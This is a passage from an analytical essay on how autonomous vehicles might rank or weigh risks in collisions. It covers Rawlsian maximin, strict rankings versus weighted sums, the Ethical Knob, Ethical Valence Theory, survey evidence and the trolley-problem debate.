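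The planner also has to look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a traffic sign where another rule takes effect. A planner with a short horizon detects no violation until the car is near the sign, when there may be too little room to finish overtaking or to drop back. In that case, the planner can only use the ranking to choose between violations that earlier braking would have prevented.

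### Protecting whoever is worst off

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Leben (2017) proposed a procedure that, like the distributive justice order, relies on Rawls's thought experiment and makes the worst outcome as good as possible, a strategy known as maximin. The procedure does not rank occupants against other road users.

The vehicle estimates every person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is highest. If manoeuvres tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities, and so on. If they are still tied after all the probabilities have been compared, it chooses between them at random.

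Leben's procedure can also use risks of serious injury, selecting the manoeuvre that gives the worst-off person the lowest risk. That person is the pedestrian under A (0.40), the occupant under B (0.15) and the pedestrian under C (0.05), so the procedure selects C. It is still a lexicographic rule, but its top item is the safety of the worst-off person, who can differ between manoeuvres.

The result is harder to accept when the groups differ in size. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a car with one passenger can brake, leaving four pedestrians with a 0.05 chance of survival each, or swerve into a wall, leaving the passenger with a 0.01 chance. Anyone the chosen manoeuvre doesn't endanger has a 0.99 chance. The procedure compares the lowest survival chance under each manoeuvre, 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving,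 so the car brakes. On these figures, braking causes about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving about 1.0. If the 0.05 and 0.01 were swapped, the car would swerve.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that maximin seems less strange to someone who really doesn't know which person they will be, and that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second point also applies to every rival procedure, so it gives no reason to prefer maximin.

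The first point can be challenged with an argument from the economist Harsanyi (1975), who thought that maximin led to absurd decisions and that people in Rawls's thought experiment would maximise their expected benefit instead. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people in the example would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79% chance if it swerved, so a self-interested person would want it to swerve. Rawls could answer that his imagined choosers don't know the odds of being any particular person, but in a collision involving one passenger and four pedestrians, it is hard to see why they should ignore the numbers.

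Like the rule that would hit the motorcyclist with the helmet, the procedure favours people who are more vulnerable to injury. It spares the passenger only because hitting the wall is slightly deadlier than being hit by the car. Leben's defenders can reasonably say that such dilemmas are too rare to make anyone give up safety equipment.

### Arguments that carry values

Another approach ranks the values behind arguments for and against each manoeuvre. *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Jeromela, 2019), a bachelor's thesis at TU Wien, explains the method and applies it to an autonomous vehicle dilemma. The method builds on a 1995 theory by Phan Minh Dung, which represents a debate as a set of arguments and the attacks between them. In 2002, Trevor Bench-Capon attached a value to each argument and ranked the values. An attack then succeeds unless the argument under attack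 has the higher-ranked value.

The three manoeuvres from the earlier example could each have an argument behind them:

- **For A:** brake in lane, because this is safest for the occupant (value: occupant safety).
- **For B:** hit the barrier, because this is safest for the pedestrian (value: pedestrian safety).
- **For C:** hit the parked car, because this gives the lowest total risk (value: least total harm).

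Each argument attacks the other two, since the vehicle can carry out only one manoeuvre. If pedestrian safety ranks first, the attacks on the argument for B fail, its attacks on the others succeed, and the vehicle hits the barrier. If another value ranks first, a different argument wins. Bench-Capon's method separates conclusions that depend on the order of values from those that hold under every order. If one manoeuvre were selected under every order, people who disagreed about values could still agree on what the vehicle should do.

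A fourth argument could be that a child is asleep in the parked car. It attacks the argument for C, and its value is protecting other road users. If least total harm ranks first, the attack fails, and the vehicle still drives into the parked car because the child was left out of the total. To prevent this, a designer would have to let arguments about facts override every value, so that the ranking decides only between arguments whose facts are right.

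The method also does not account for amounts unless someone writes them into the arguments. "Safest for the pedestrian" has the same force whether the next-best manoeuvre is 3 percentage points worse or 38. Jeromela found a related limit when he tried to extend the method with propositional logic, which joins simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". The logic could not represent his vehicle dilemma satisfactorily.

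### When a tiny gain outweighs a large loss

The main objection to strict rankings is that the smallest gain on the top item outweighs any loss below it. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of violation scores, (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first pair wins because its first score is 0.001 lower, even though its second score is fifty times as high. Similarly, a vehicle that puts other road users first would increase its occupant's risk from 0.04 to 0.90 if that reduced a pedestrian's risk from 0.0500 to 0.0499.

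This problem would come up constantly in practice. When scores are continuous estimates, two manoeuvres almost never tie exactly, so the first of the eight concerns would almost always decide the choice alone. The planner's estimates are also uncertain by far more than 0.0001, so random error would often determine the choice, which could change the next time the planner recalculated.

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls to an assumption called continuity. Roughly, it means that a person will accept a small enough chance of disaster for the sake of a lesser benefit. Most people do this when they cross a road to buy a coffee. A strict ranking doesn't allow this trade-off, so a vehicle that ranked the risk to people outside it first would usually have to stay parked.

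A defender of strict priority could say that it applies to harms, not to small chances of harm. It is plausibly wrong to kill one person to spare any number of others a headache, but much less plausibly wrong to add a one-in-a-billion risk of death for the same purpose. But a planner always chooses between chances of harm, so this defence does not help unless someone specifies which chances are small enough to ignore.

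One way to do this is to add a tolerance, so that the planner treats differences in risk below, say, 0.05 as ties. If other road users come first, B and C now tie on the pedestrian's risk (0.02 and 0.05), and C wins because it is much safer for the occupant. If occupants come first, A and C tie on the occupant's risk (0.01 and 0.04), and C wins because it is much safer for the pedestrian. People who disagree about the order can therefore agree on the manoeuvre.

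The cost is that ties of this kind are not transitive. A risk of 0.02 ties with 0.06, and 0.06 ties with 0.10, but 0.02 does not tie with 0.10. This can leave the planner without a best option:

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Occupant's risk |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the ranking puts other road users first, Y beats X because they tie on the pedestrian's risk and Y is safer for the occupant. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because a difference of 0.08 in the pedestrian's risk is too large to count as a tie. If the planner compares two manoeuvres at a time and keeps the winner, it can select any of the three, depending on which pair it compares first.

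The planner could instead keep every manoeuvre within 0.05 of the best one on the top item. It would then keep X and Y, and choose Y. This rule always selects a manoeuvre, but the choice can depend on another manoeuvre that the vehicle would not have used. If a cyclist blocks X, the lowest remaining pedestrian risk is 0.06, Z is now within 0.05 of it, and the planner switches from Y to Z.

Halder and colleagues avoid both problems by grouping risks into fixed bands and treating risks in the same band as equal. For example, one band could cover risks above zero and up to 0.05, and the next could cover risks above 0.05 and up to 0.10. Both rankings still select C, but the outcome now depends on where the boundaries lie. If C's risk to the pedestrian were 0.051, a ranking that puts other road users first would select B again, even though 0.051 and 0.099 would count as equal. Zero also has its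 own band, so even a tiny violation still ranks worse than none.

In tests on 10,000 randomly generated planning problems, using more bands reduced the error, defined as extra violation compared with the strict ranking. However, the objection arises from the strict ranking itself. Very narrow bands follow that ranking closely and bring back most of its sensitivity to small differences.

A threshold compares each manoeuvre with a fixed level instead of with the other manoeuvres, so it doesn't create cycles. If any pedestrian risk up to 0.05 counts as acceptable, B and C both pass, and the planner chooses C because it has the lower occupant risk. But below the threshold, the pedestrian's risk doesn't affect the choice, so the planner would raise it from 0.001 to 0.049 for a trivial benefit to the occupant. Above the threshold, the original objection still applies.

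Since small risks add up across a fleet, a threshold for single manoeuvres also needs a limit on the total.

### Rankings and weighted sums

Weights address the objection by setting a rate at which a lower item can compensate for a higher one. In the three-manoeuvre example, C has the lowest weighted sum when the pedestrian's risk counts between about 0.09 and 3.7 times as much as the occupant's. The planner picks B above that range and A below it. People could therefore disagree widely about the weights and still choose C.

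Large weights can imitate a ranking in many cases, but no fixed set of weights works in every case. If the pedestrian's risk is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as the occupant's, a difference of 0.0001 in the pedestrian's risk still counts for less than a difference of 0.2 in the occupant's. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point to the stronger result that no formula can turn two continuous scores into one number that always preserves their lexicographic order.

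If such a formula existed, its results for each pedestrian risk would span a range of numbers as the occupant risk varied, and the ranges for different pedestrian risks could not overlap. Every range contains a fraction, so each pedestrian risk would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because pedestrian risk can be any real number between 0 and 1, and there are more of those than there are fractions.

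Once someone has divided risk into a finite number of bands, an ordinary optimiser can follow a ranking exactly by minimising a single score. In this example, each person's risk falls into one of 20 bands of width 0.05, numbered from 1, with 0 for no risk. A manoeuvre's score is the pedestrian's band multiplied by 21, plus the occupant's band. A scores 8 × 21 + 1 = 169, B scores 1 × 21 + 3 = 24, and C scores 1 × 21 + 1 = 22, so the optimiser chooses C, which has the lowest score. The occupant's band can never exceed 20, so no difference in it can outweigh a one-band difference in the pedestrian's. Halder and colleagues use a binary version of this method.

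Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) approximate a strict ranking in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. They put safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency in four tiers, with weights that differ by orders of magnitude. They say this gives a "priority bias" rather than strict priority, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. Their formula squares each violation, so it penalises small violations very lightly. With invented weights of 10,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, a safety violation of 0.01 gets a penalty of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, the same as a comfort violation of 1.

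Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose the parked car is gone and the third option is manoeuvre E, with risks of 0.13 for the pedestrian and 0.12 for the occupant. E beats B only if the pedestrian's risk has less than 0.27 times the weight of the occupant's, and it beats A only if that ratio is more than 0.41. No weighting meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never picks E. Leben's procedure does, because E's worst risk, 0.13, is lower than the worst risk under A or B.

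Engineers who want a strict ranking without bands usually optimise one item at a time. The software finds the best score on the top item, then holds that score fixed while improving the next. This takes longer with each item added. The search can also get stuck, because optimisers often improve a path in small steps and stop when no small step helps, even if a much better path exists. Penlington and colleagues keep all the items in one weighted sum from the start and gradually shrink the weights on the lower ones, so the lower items can guide the search before their influence fades.

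In simulation, the two methods tied in 117 of 150 recorded traffic scenes. In a few of the others, the item-by-item method did much worse, and in two the vehicle drove off the road and stopped. Another test used 15 constructed versions of a scene in which a car cuts in front of the vehicle and brakes to join a traffic jam. The vehicle waited behind the jam every time under the item-by-item method, but changed into the free lane in 14 versions under the new method, which gave the better result in 13.

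That count treats differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as ties. Across all 15 versions, the new method's average violation of the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, was 0.0038, compared with 0.00006 for the old method. A strict ranking of those averages would put the old method first, even though it stayed in the traffic jam.

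## Selfish, altruistic and sacrificial choices

Whether a planner uses a ranking or a weighted sum, its choice can make some people safer by putting others at greater risk. A choice is selfish if it lowers the occupants' risk by raising that of other road users. It is altruistic if it lowers other road users' risk by raising the occupants' risk within a stated limit, and sacrificial if the increase exceeds that limit.

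These labels compare the chosen manoeuvre with a baseline, meaning another manoeuvre that the vehicle could have carried out instead. If ΔO is the change in the occupants' risk, ΔR the change in other road users' risk and L the limit, the classes are:

| Class | Occupants' risk | Other road users' risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | ΔO < 0 | ΔR > 0 |
| Altruistic | 0 < ΔO ≤ L | ΔR < 0 |
| Sacrificial | ΔO > L | ΔR < 0 |

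The manoeuvre needs no label when both risks fall or both rise, because it is then better for everyone or worse for everyone.

These are working definitions, not established terms. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) also uses three categories, but they are altruistic, impartial and egoistic, and they describe a vehicle's settings, not its choices. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) limits how much harm altruism may cause the occupants, but it describes only two policies.

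### How the labels depend on the baseline and the limit

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a vehicle with one occupant. Braking in lane (A) gives the pedestrian a 0.40 risk of serious injury and the occupant a 0.01 risk. Swerving into a barrier (B) gives the pedestrian a 0.02 risk and the occupant 0.15, while swerving into an empty parked car (C) gives the pedestrian 0.05 and the occupant 0.04.

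The baseline is braking in lane (A), and the limit on extra risk to the occupant is 0.05. Hitting the parked car (C) is altruistic, because it adds 0.03 to the occupant's risk and takes 0.35 off the pedestrian's. B is sacrificial, because it adds 0.14 to the occupant's risk, which is over the limit. As the baseline, A has no label, but choosing it over C is selfish, because it lowers the occupant's risk by 0.03 and raises the pedestrian's by 0.35.

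| Baseline | A: brake in lane | B: barrier | C: parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Sacrificial | Altruistic |
| B | Selfish | – | Selfish |
| C | Selfish | Sacrificial | – |

C is altruistic compared with A and selfish compared with B. A manufacturer could exploit this by declaring its vehicle's default manoeuvre to be the baseline. The default could then never count as selfish, however much it endangered pedestrians.

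The manoeuvre with the lowest total risk, here C, is a fairer baseline because it gives both groups equal weight. Since no other manoeuvre has a lower total, a selfish choice must add at least as much risk for other people as it removes for the occupants. An altruistic or sacrificial choice must add at least as much risk for the occupants as it removes for other people. Moving from C to B, for example, raises the occupant's risk by 0.11 and lowers the pedestrian's by 0.03. Calling a choice altruistic therefore doesn't imply approval under this baseline. The drawback is that the planner has to estimate everyone's risk to find the baseline, whereas it can identify braking in lane without any estimates.

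The limit matters just as much. With A as the baseline, a limit of 0.02 would make C sacrificial, and a limit of 0.20 would make B altruistic. A limit can also apply to deaths instead of risk. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) counts the deaths that an action guarantees inside a vehicle, minus those that no action could prevent. It sets the limit at zero to represent a policy, attributed to Mercedes-Benz, of saving the person in the car. By that measure B is not sacrificial, because a 0.15 risk does not guarantee that anyone will die.

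The same paper points out that one car's limit can change the dilemma facing another car, because it rules out some of the ways the two could avoid the worst outcome. If a fleet shared a single limit, it might sacrifice an occupant of one Mercedes to save two in another, which would break the promise made to the first occupant.

### Whose sacrifice it is

A vehicle has no life to sacrifice. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue that machines cannot make ethical decisions, but that people can reasonably judge the effects of what machines do. They imagine a coffee machine that gives free coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no opinion about age or sex, but the people it serves would still call the result discrimination, and its designers would have to fix it.

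Whether an occupant's death is self-sacrifice depends on who chose the ethical setting, the ranking or weighting that the vehicle uses. If an adult sets her own car to protect pedestrians and later dies because of it, she has taken a risk for others. If the manufacturer chose the setting and never told her, the manufacturer has sacrificed her, even though the car made the same manoeuvre. A child who dies in the back seat has not sacrificed herself in either case, because she did not choose the setting.

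In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović bases an objection on Kant's principle about using people merely as a means. He argues that using someone is acceptable only if they consent or if others can reasonably presume that they would. He can presume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that Bracanović's car avoids hitting the back of a truck. He makes the same objection to a state that sacrifices some people to save more.

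"Using" the occupant is a poor description of most of these cases, because a car that swerves into a wall to miss a pedestrian would miss the pedestrian just as well if it were empty. The stronger objection is that someone has exposed the occupant to grave danger without the occupant's agreement.

An adult who gets into a vehicle accepts the ordinary risks of travel, but not necessarily a policy she has never heard of. Consent is easier to presume for an altruistic choice than for a sacrificial one. Many people would put up with a bruise, or a slightly higher chance of injury, to avoid killing someone. Evans and colleagues (2020) similarly suggest that an occupant may accept some harm for others, but not death or a seriously disabling injury. If a company published its limit on such harm, riders could at least know what they were agreeing to.

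### The Ethical Knob

Contissa and colleagues would let the occupant decide. They imagine a control, the Ethical Knob, that the occupant sets before any emergency. In its simplest form it has three positions:

- **Altruistic:** the vehicle always sacrifices its occupants to save other people.
- **Impartial:** the vehicle minimises the number of deaths, and uses a default or a random choice if the numbers are equal.
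- **Egoistic:** the vehicle always sacrifices other people to save its occupants.

A parent could turn the knob towards egoism when a child is on board. If the occupants are not in danger, the knob has no effect, and the vehicle minimises deaths.

The main reason for the proposal is legal. A human driver who kills a pedestrian to save his own life may be able to plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is not in danger, so this defence may not protect her. With the knob, the person choosing is again someone whose life is at stake, although he might still have to pay compensation.

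Since a vehicle can rarely be certain who will die, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. Its position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight of an occupant's life, and the weight of another person's life is

y = 1 − x

The vehicle multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death, and picks the manoeuvre with the lower result. The first, second and fourth rows of this table use figures from the article, and the third shows what an impartial setting would do in the situation in the second row:

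| Knob position x | Occupant's chance of death if the vehicle swerves | Other person's chance of death if it continues | Score for swerving | Score for continuing | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Continue |

If several people are in danger, the vehicle multiplies each group's score by the number of people in that group. With four occupants and two other people, the scores in the first row become 1.20 and 0.72, and the vehicle continues.

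In the last row, the vehicle kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its occupant a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal and say each legal system should set a threshold for acceptable selfishness. They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, both the manufacturer and the occupant would be liable. They credit this point to Lin's *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014), which argues against adjustable ethics settings.

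The knob's positions do not correspond to the three classes of choice, because a weight sets the rate at which the vehicle trades one person's risk for another's but does not cap the risk to either. At x = 0.6, the occupant's life counts one and a half times as much as anyone else's, which is mildly egoistic. Yet in the first row, the vehicle exposes the occupant to a 50% chance of death, which is sacrificial under almost any limit.

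The exact knob position can also matter less than it seems, because the wide range of weights that selects C in the earlier example corresponds to positions from about 0.21 to 0.92. Contissa and colleagues analysed the law and worked out the arithmetic, but they did not test the knob in a vehicle or with users.

### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory includes the limit that the knob lacks. It gives everyone on the road a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severe their injury would be. It also gives everyone a valence, a rank for how acceptable society finds it to protect them. In the researchers' example, young pedestrians rank first, followed by old pedestrians, young people in vehicles, old people in vehicles, adult pedestrians and finally adults in vehicles. The researchers recognise that ranking by age conflicts with German ethical guidelines,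 and suggest that ranking by type of road user might be acceptable.

A rule called a moral profile then combines the claims and valences. Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to the vehicle's occupants is severe. Threshold egoism protects the occupants unless the risk to anyone with a higher valence is severe.

The procedure works like this:

1. The planner checks whether any action avoids endangering the occupants, avoids endangering other road users and obeys traffic law. If one does, ordinary planning continues.
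2. If none does, the planner estimates the harm to each person in each possible collision. It multiplies the person's sudden change in speed by a factor for their vulnerability.
3. It averages these harms over the ways in which the action might turn out. In the example, most actions have an 80% chance of going as planned and a 10% chance of ending on each neighbouring path.
4. It compares the change in speed with a limit for severe injury. The limit is 7.78 metres per second for a frontal crash, 5.56 for a crash on the driver's side and 6.94 for a pedestrian.
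5. Under risk-averse altruism, it keeps the actions that stay within the limit for the occupants and picks the one with the least expected harm to the person with the highest valence. If no action stays within the limit, it minimises the occupants' expected harm instead. Threshold egoism reverses the two roles.

Evans and colleagues simulated a vehicle that has to hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. They ran the scene at two speeds:

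| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |
| 15 metres per second (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |

At the lower speed, hitting the wall changes the vehicle's speed by 6.07 metres per second, which is within the limit, so the altruist vehicle hits the wall to spare the pedestrian. At the higher speed, the change is 14.2 metres per second, far above the limit, so the altruist vehicle runs over the pedestrian to protect its occupants.

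If hitting the pedestrian is the baseline, the altruist vehicle makes the altruistic choice but not the sacrificial one, as its designers intended. The egoist vehicle does the opposite. It hits the pedestrian when the alternative is a moderate crash for its occupants, but drives them into the wall when that crash is much worse, because the danger to the pedestrian is then severe too.

The altruist profile therefore gives the pedestrian the least protection at the speed most likely to kill her. Its choice also changes abruptly, because the vehicle would hit the wall at 7.7 metres per second, but if the wall impact would be at 7.9 it would hit the pedestrian instead, although the occupants' risk has barely changed. Evans and colleagues concede that switching completely from one person's safety to another's may look extreme, and mention minimising both harms as an alternative. Their scene is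 calculated with simplified physics and perfect knowledge of everyone's position, so it shows that the procedure runs but not that it would work on a road.

### What people say they want

The best-known evidence on sacrifice comes from 2015, before driverless taxis carried the public. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of Americans, each with 182 to 451 participants. In the first, 76% said it was more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, support depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

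The answers changed when participants thought about their own car. In the third survey, they rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more people. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among types of software. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

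Respondents also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to minimise casualties. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 with such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because people wanted others to have self-sacrificing cars but wanted to ride in protective ones themselves.

These surveys measured what people said about a product they could not yet buy, in scenarios where it was certain who would die. The participants came from a paid online panel that does not necessarily represent the US population. The researchers warned that the issue was very new to the public and that opinions might change.

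A later survey of 460 people in China found a smaller gap and a different pattern. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked whether participants would design a car with each of four algorithms and whether they would buy one:

| Algorithm | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sacrifice the few to save the many | 55.7% | 44.1% |
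| Rawlsian: minimise the highest risk of death | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| Egoist: protect the car's owner | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid: protect the owner, but otherwise save the most pedestrians | 83.9% | 77.4% |

The utilitarian car again lost support when people considered buying it. But most participants also rejected the egoist car, which was no more popular with prospective buyers than the utilitarian one. This weakens the claim that people simply want a car that puts them first.

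The hybrid result is harder to interpret. When the car must choose between its owner and five pedestrians, the hybrid kills the pedestrians, as the egoist car does. The two differ only when the owner is not at risk. Yet nearly twice as many people would buy the hybrid as the egoist car, perhaps because its description also mentions saving the majority. Sui also presented the algorithms in a fixed order with the hybrid last, so some participants may have seen it as a welcome compromise after the others.

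People may also act differently from how they say they would in a survey. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had 189 people drive a car in virtual reality. In the self-sacrifice trials, the driver could hit a group of two to seven people standing in the road or change lanes and go over a cliff. About half of the drivers consistently chose the cliff, even when the group was only two people. In the model that best fitted everyone's choices, drivers sacrificed themselves once the group reached five. About 95% of trials were consistent with each person having a fixed group size at which they switch.

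Nobody's life was at stake, which makes self-sacrifice easier to choose. Some participants said afterwards that they had driven into the group because the car seemed too slow to kill anyone, so they were comparing injuries to others with their own death. All participants also steered the car themselves, and someone willing to drive off a cliff to save five strangers may not be willing to let a company's software make that decision for her.

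### Personal settings and a mandatory one

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a single mandatory setting that minimises harm, because selfish choices may leave everyone worse off if people can choose their own settings. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their example, in which three people travel in two cars and an unavoidable collision causes an average of 1.5 deaths with selfish settings but 1 with the mandatory setting.

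These figures make sense if two people are in one car, one is in the other, and everyone in one of the cars will die. Suppose each person is equally likely to be the one travelling alone, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose software decides. If the cars minimise deaths, the person alone always dies. If they are selfish, the deciding car kills everyone in the other car, so one or two people die, with equal probability.

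The same assumptions give the chance of death for one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna:

| Johanna's setting | The others minimise deaths | The others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Her setting makes a difference only when she is alone and her car decides, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In that case, the selfish setting saves her and kills the other two, so it lowers her risk by 1/6 whatever the others do. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because if everyone chooses the selfish setting, each person's risk is 1/2, compared with 1/3 if nobody does. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should prescribe one rule, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

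A similar conflict can arise when no one's life is at risk at the start. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an experiment in which a person controlled one car and software controlled another. One car had to change lanes while the other stayed in its lane. The researchers told participants to drive either "considerately" or "as if in a rush", and gave the software a similar goal. When both cars behaved selfishly, putting their own manoeuvres first, they crashed, which endangered the people the selfish behaviour should have benefited.

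Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on people not knowing which position they will be in. In their example, a person who always travels alone would die every time under the mandatory rule but only half the time if all cars were selfish, so she has a reason to vote against the rule. A person who always shares a car has an equally strong reason to vote for it. Someone who mostly walks has no setting to choose but is still affected by the settings other people use.

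Bracanović accepts the case against selfish settings but also rejects the mandatory setting. He argues that a state that prescribes the setting takes a life-and-death moral decision away from individuals, and that a majority vote would not make the rule right. He also compares the mandatory setting to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris, in which a lottery picks healthy people to be killed so that their organs can save others. Even if the lottery saved lives, people would live in fear of it.

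The lottery is a poor analogy for Johanna's collision, because the healthy people were safe until someone picked them, while everyone in the two cars is already in danger. The rule also reduces each person's average risk, which should reduce fear if people understand it. The analogy works better for a bystander on the pavement who was safe until a vehicle swerved towards her.

Bracanović himself proposes that vehicles have no ethics settings, and so no rules for choosing one life over another. Nobody would then decide in advance whose life counts for more. But the vehicle still has to do something, and its default isn't neutral, even if nobody has examined it, because it distributes the risk. If the vehicle always brakes in lane, the pedestrian in the earlier example has a 0.40 risk, although hitting the parked car would have cut it to 0.05.

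Bonnefon and colleagues raise the most practical objection to a mandatory setting, which is that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it puts people off buying autonomous vehicles. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10,000 road deaths a year, switching to autonomous vehicles would reduce this to 1,000, and a mandatory setting would prevent another 10 a year. If the law delayed the switch by one year, it would cause 9,000 extra deaths, as many as the setting would prevent in 900 years.

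That calculation depends on whether people would actually avoid the vehicles. The surveys asked about buying a car, but many people now encounter autonomous vehicles as taxis, whose operators choose the software. Someone deciding whether to take a ten-minute ride may think more about the price and the overall crash record than about a dilemma she will almost certainly never face.

As a compromise, people could choose their own setting up to a legal limit on selfishness, as Contissa and colleagues suggest. If everyone were as self-interested as Gogoll and Müller assume, they would all choose the most selfish setting allowed, and the legal limit would in effect become the mandatory setting. Sui's results on buyers and Faulhaber's on drivers suggest that many people would choose a less selfish setting.

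## Virtues and judgement in ordinary traffic

The arguments over selfish and sacrificial settings mostly concern collisions in which someone is bound to get hurt. Some philosophers think these are the wrong cases to start with, because an autonomous vehicle spends nearly all its time on smaller decisions, such as how fast to approach a crossing or whether to let another car merge.

### The dispute over trolley cases

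In a trolley case, an agent has to choose between two harms and knows exactly what each choice will cause. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) gives four reasons for caution in applying such cases to autonomous vehicles. A vehicle moving slowly enough to choose between harms can usually avoid the collision, while a faster one may not have enough control to carry out its choice. Trolley cases suit software that follows written rules, but engineers increasingly train neural networks instead. Trolley cases elicit one person's moral verdict, but a society whose members disagree needs a compromise. They also leave out the uncertainty of real traffic.

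Himmelreich would rather study a crossing with a poor view, a left turn across oncoming traffic or a busy junction. For each of these, software needs a specific answer, such as a speed, that every vehicle in the fleet will use. In a popular version of the argument, Himmelreich calls extreme situations "a distraction".

People in the industry tend to start from ordinary driving too. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), four of whose seven authors work at Waymo, opens with the first person killed by a car in the United States. Henry Bliss stepped off a New York streetcar in 1899, and a car hit him as it squeezed between the streetcar and a parked truck. The useful question is whether the driver should have slowed down before entering the gap, since as far as anyone knows he never had to choose between victims.

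Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* answers that even very rare dilemmas need a plan. If people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, a case that arises once every 12 billion miles will happen about 1,000 times a year. Himmelreich accepts that rare cases will eventually happen, and none of his four objections depends on their rarity.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) defends a narrower use of trolley cases. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes many real gases well although no real gas is ideal. Similarly, a simplified case can show whether a feature of an action matters morally.

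In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the autonomous vehicle brakes, he will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into him, he will die, but the crowd will be safe. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If he is right, total harm cannot be the only thing that matters, and designers have a reason to distinguish harm the vehicle does from harm it fails to prevent. Gerdes and Thornton's collision rules reflect this distinction, but the eight concerns of Millan Blanquel and colleagues do not.

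Keeling also answers the point about uncertainty well, arguing that someone has to decide what makes an outcome bad before a planner can weigh uncertain outcomes. On politics, he agrees that a solution needs broad public acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority could favour an immoral rule.

He concedes that the objection is decisive against algorithms, such as Leben's, that take a trolley case as input and return a permitted action. These algorithms assume that the number of people in danger and each person's chance of survival are known. They also need explicit rules, which a trained network does not have.

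This concession affects most of the crash rankings described so far. It is right about knowledge but less convincing about explicit rules, because a separate safety check, such as Waymo's or Zoox's, could apply a rule that the network never learned.

Even on Keeling's account, trolley cases leave many questions about ordinary driving unanswered. They may show that running into a pedestrian is worse than failing to protect one, but not how many seconds saved would justify a one-in-a-million risk. Basl and Behrends note in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that accident programming has dominated a debate that should also cover how these vehicles interact with human drivers.

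### Practical wisdom at the wheel

In *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, Gibea and Uszkai (2026) approach that interaction through virtue ethics. Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to work out the right thing to do in a particular situation. For a driver, this means knowing what is permissible, how to do it and when.

A driver can handle a car skillfully and still be reckless. A good driver is skilled, cares about other people and follows the rules because they benefit everyone. A wise driver also notices when the rules do not fit the situation and finds a safe way through.

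Part of this wisdom is knowing local conditions. Drivers in Bucharest have to move off quickly at a green light and merge briskly. Many people in Thessaloniki ride mopeds and scooters, so a wise driver visiting from Bucharest would drive less aggressively there, even on equally crowded streets. Another part is anticipation, because a driver who anticipates what traffic will do has more manoeuvres to choose from than one who applies the right rule late.

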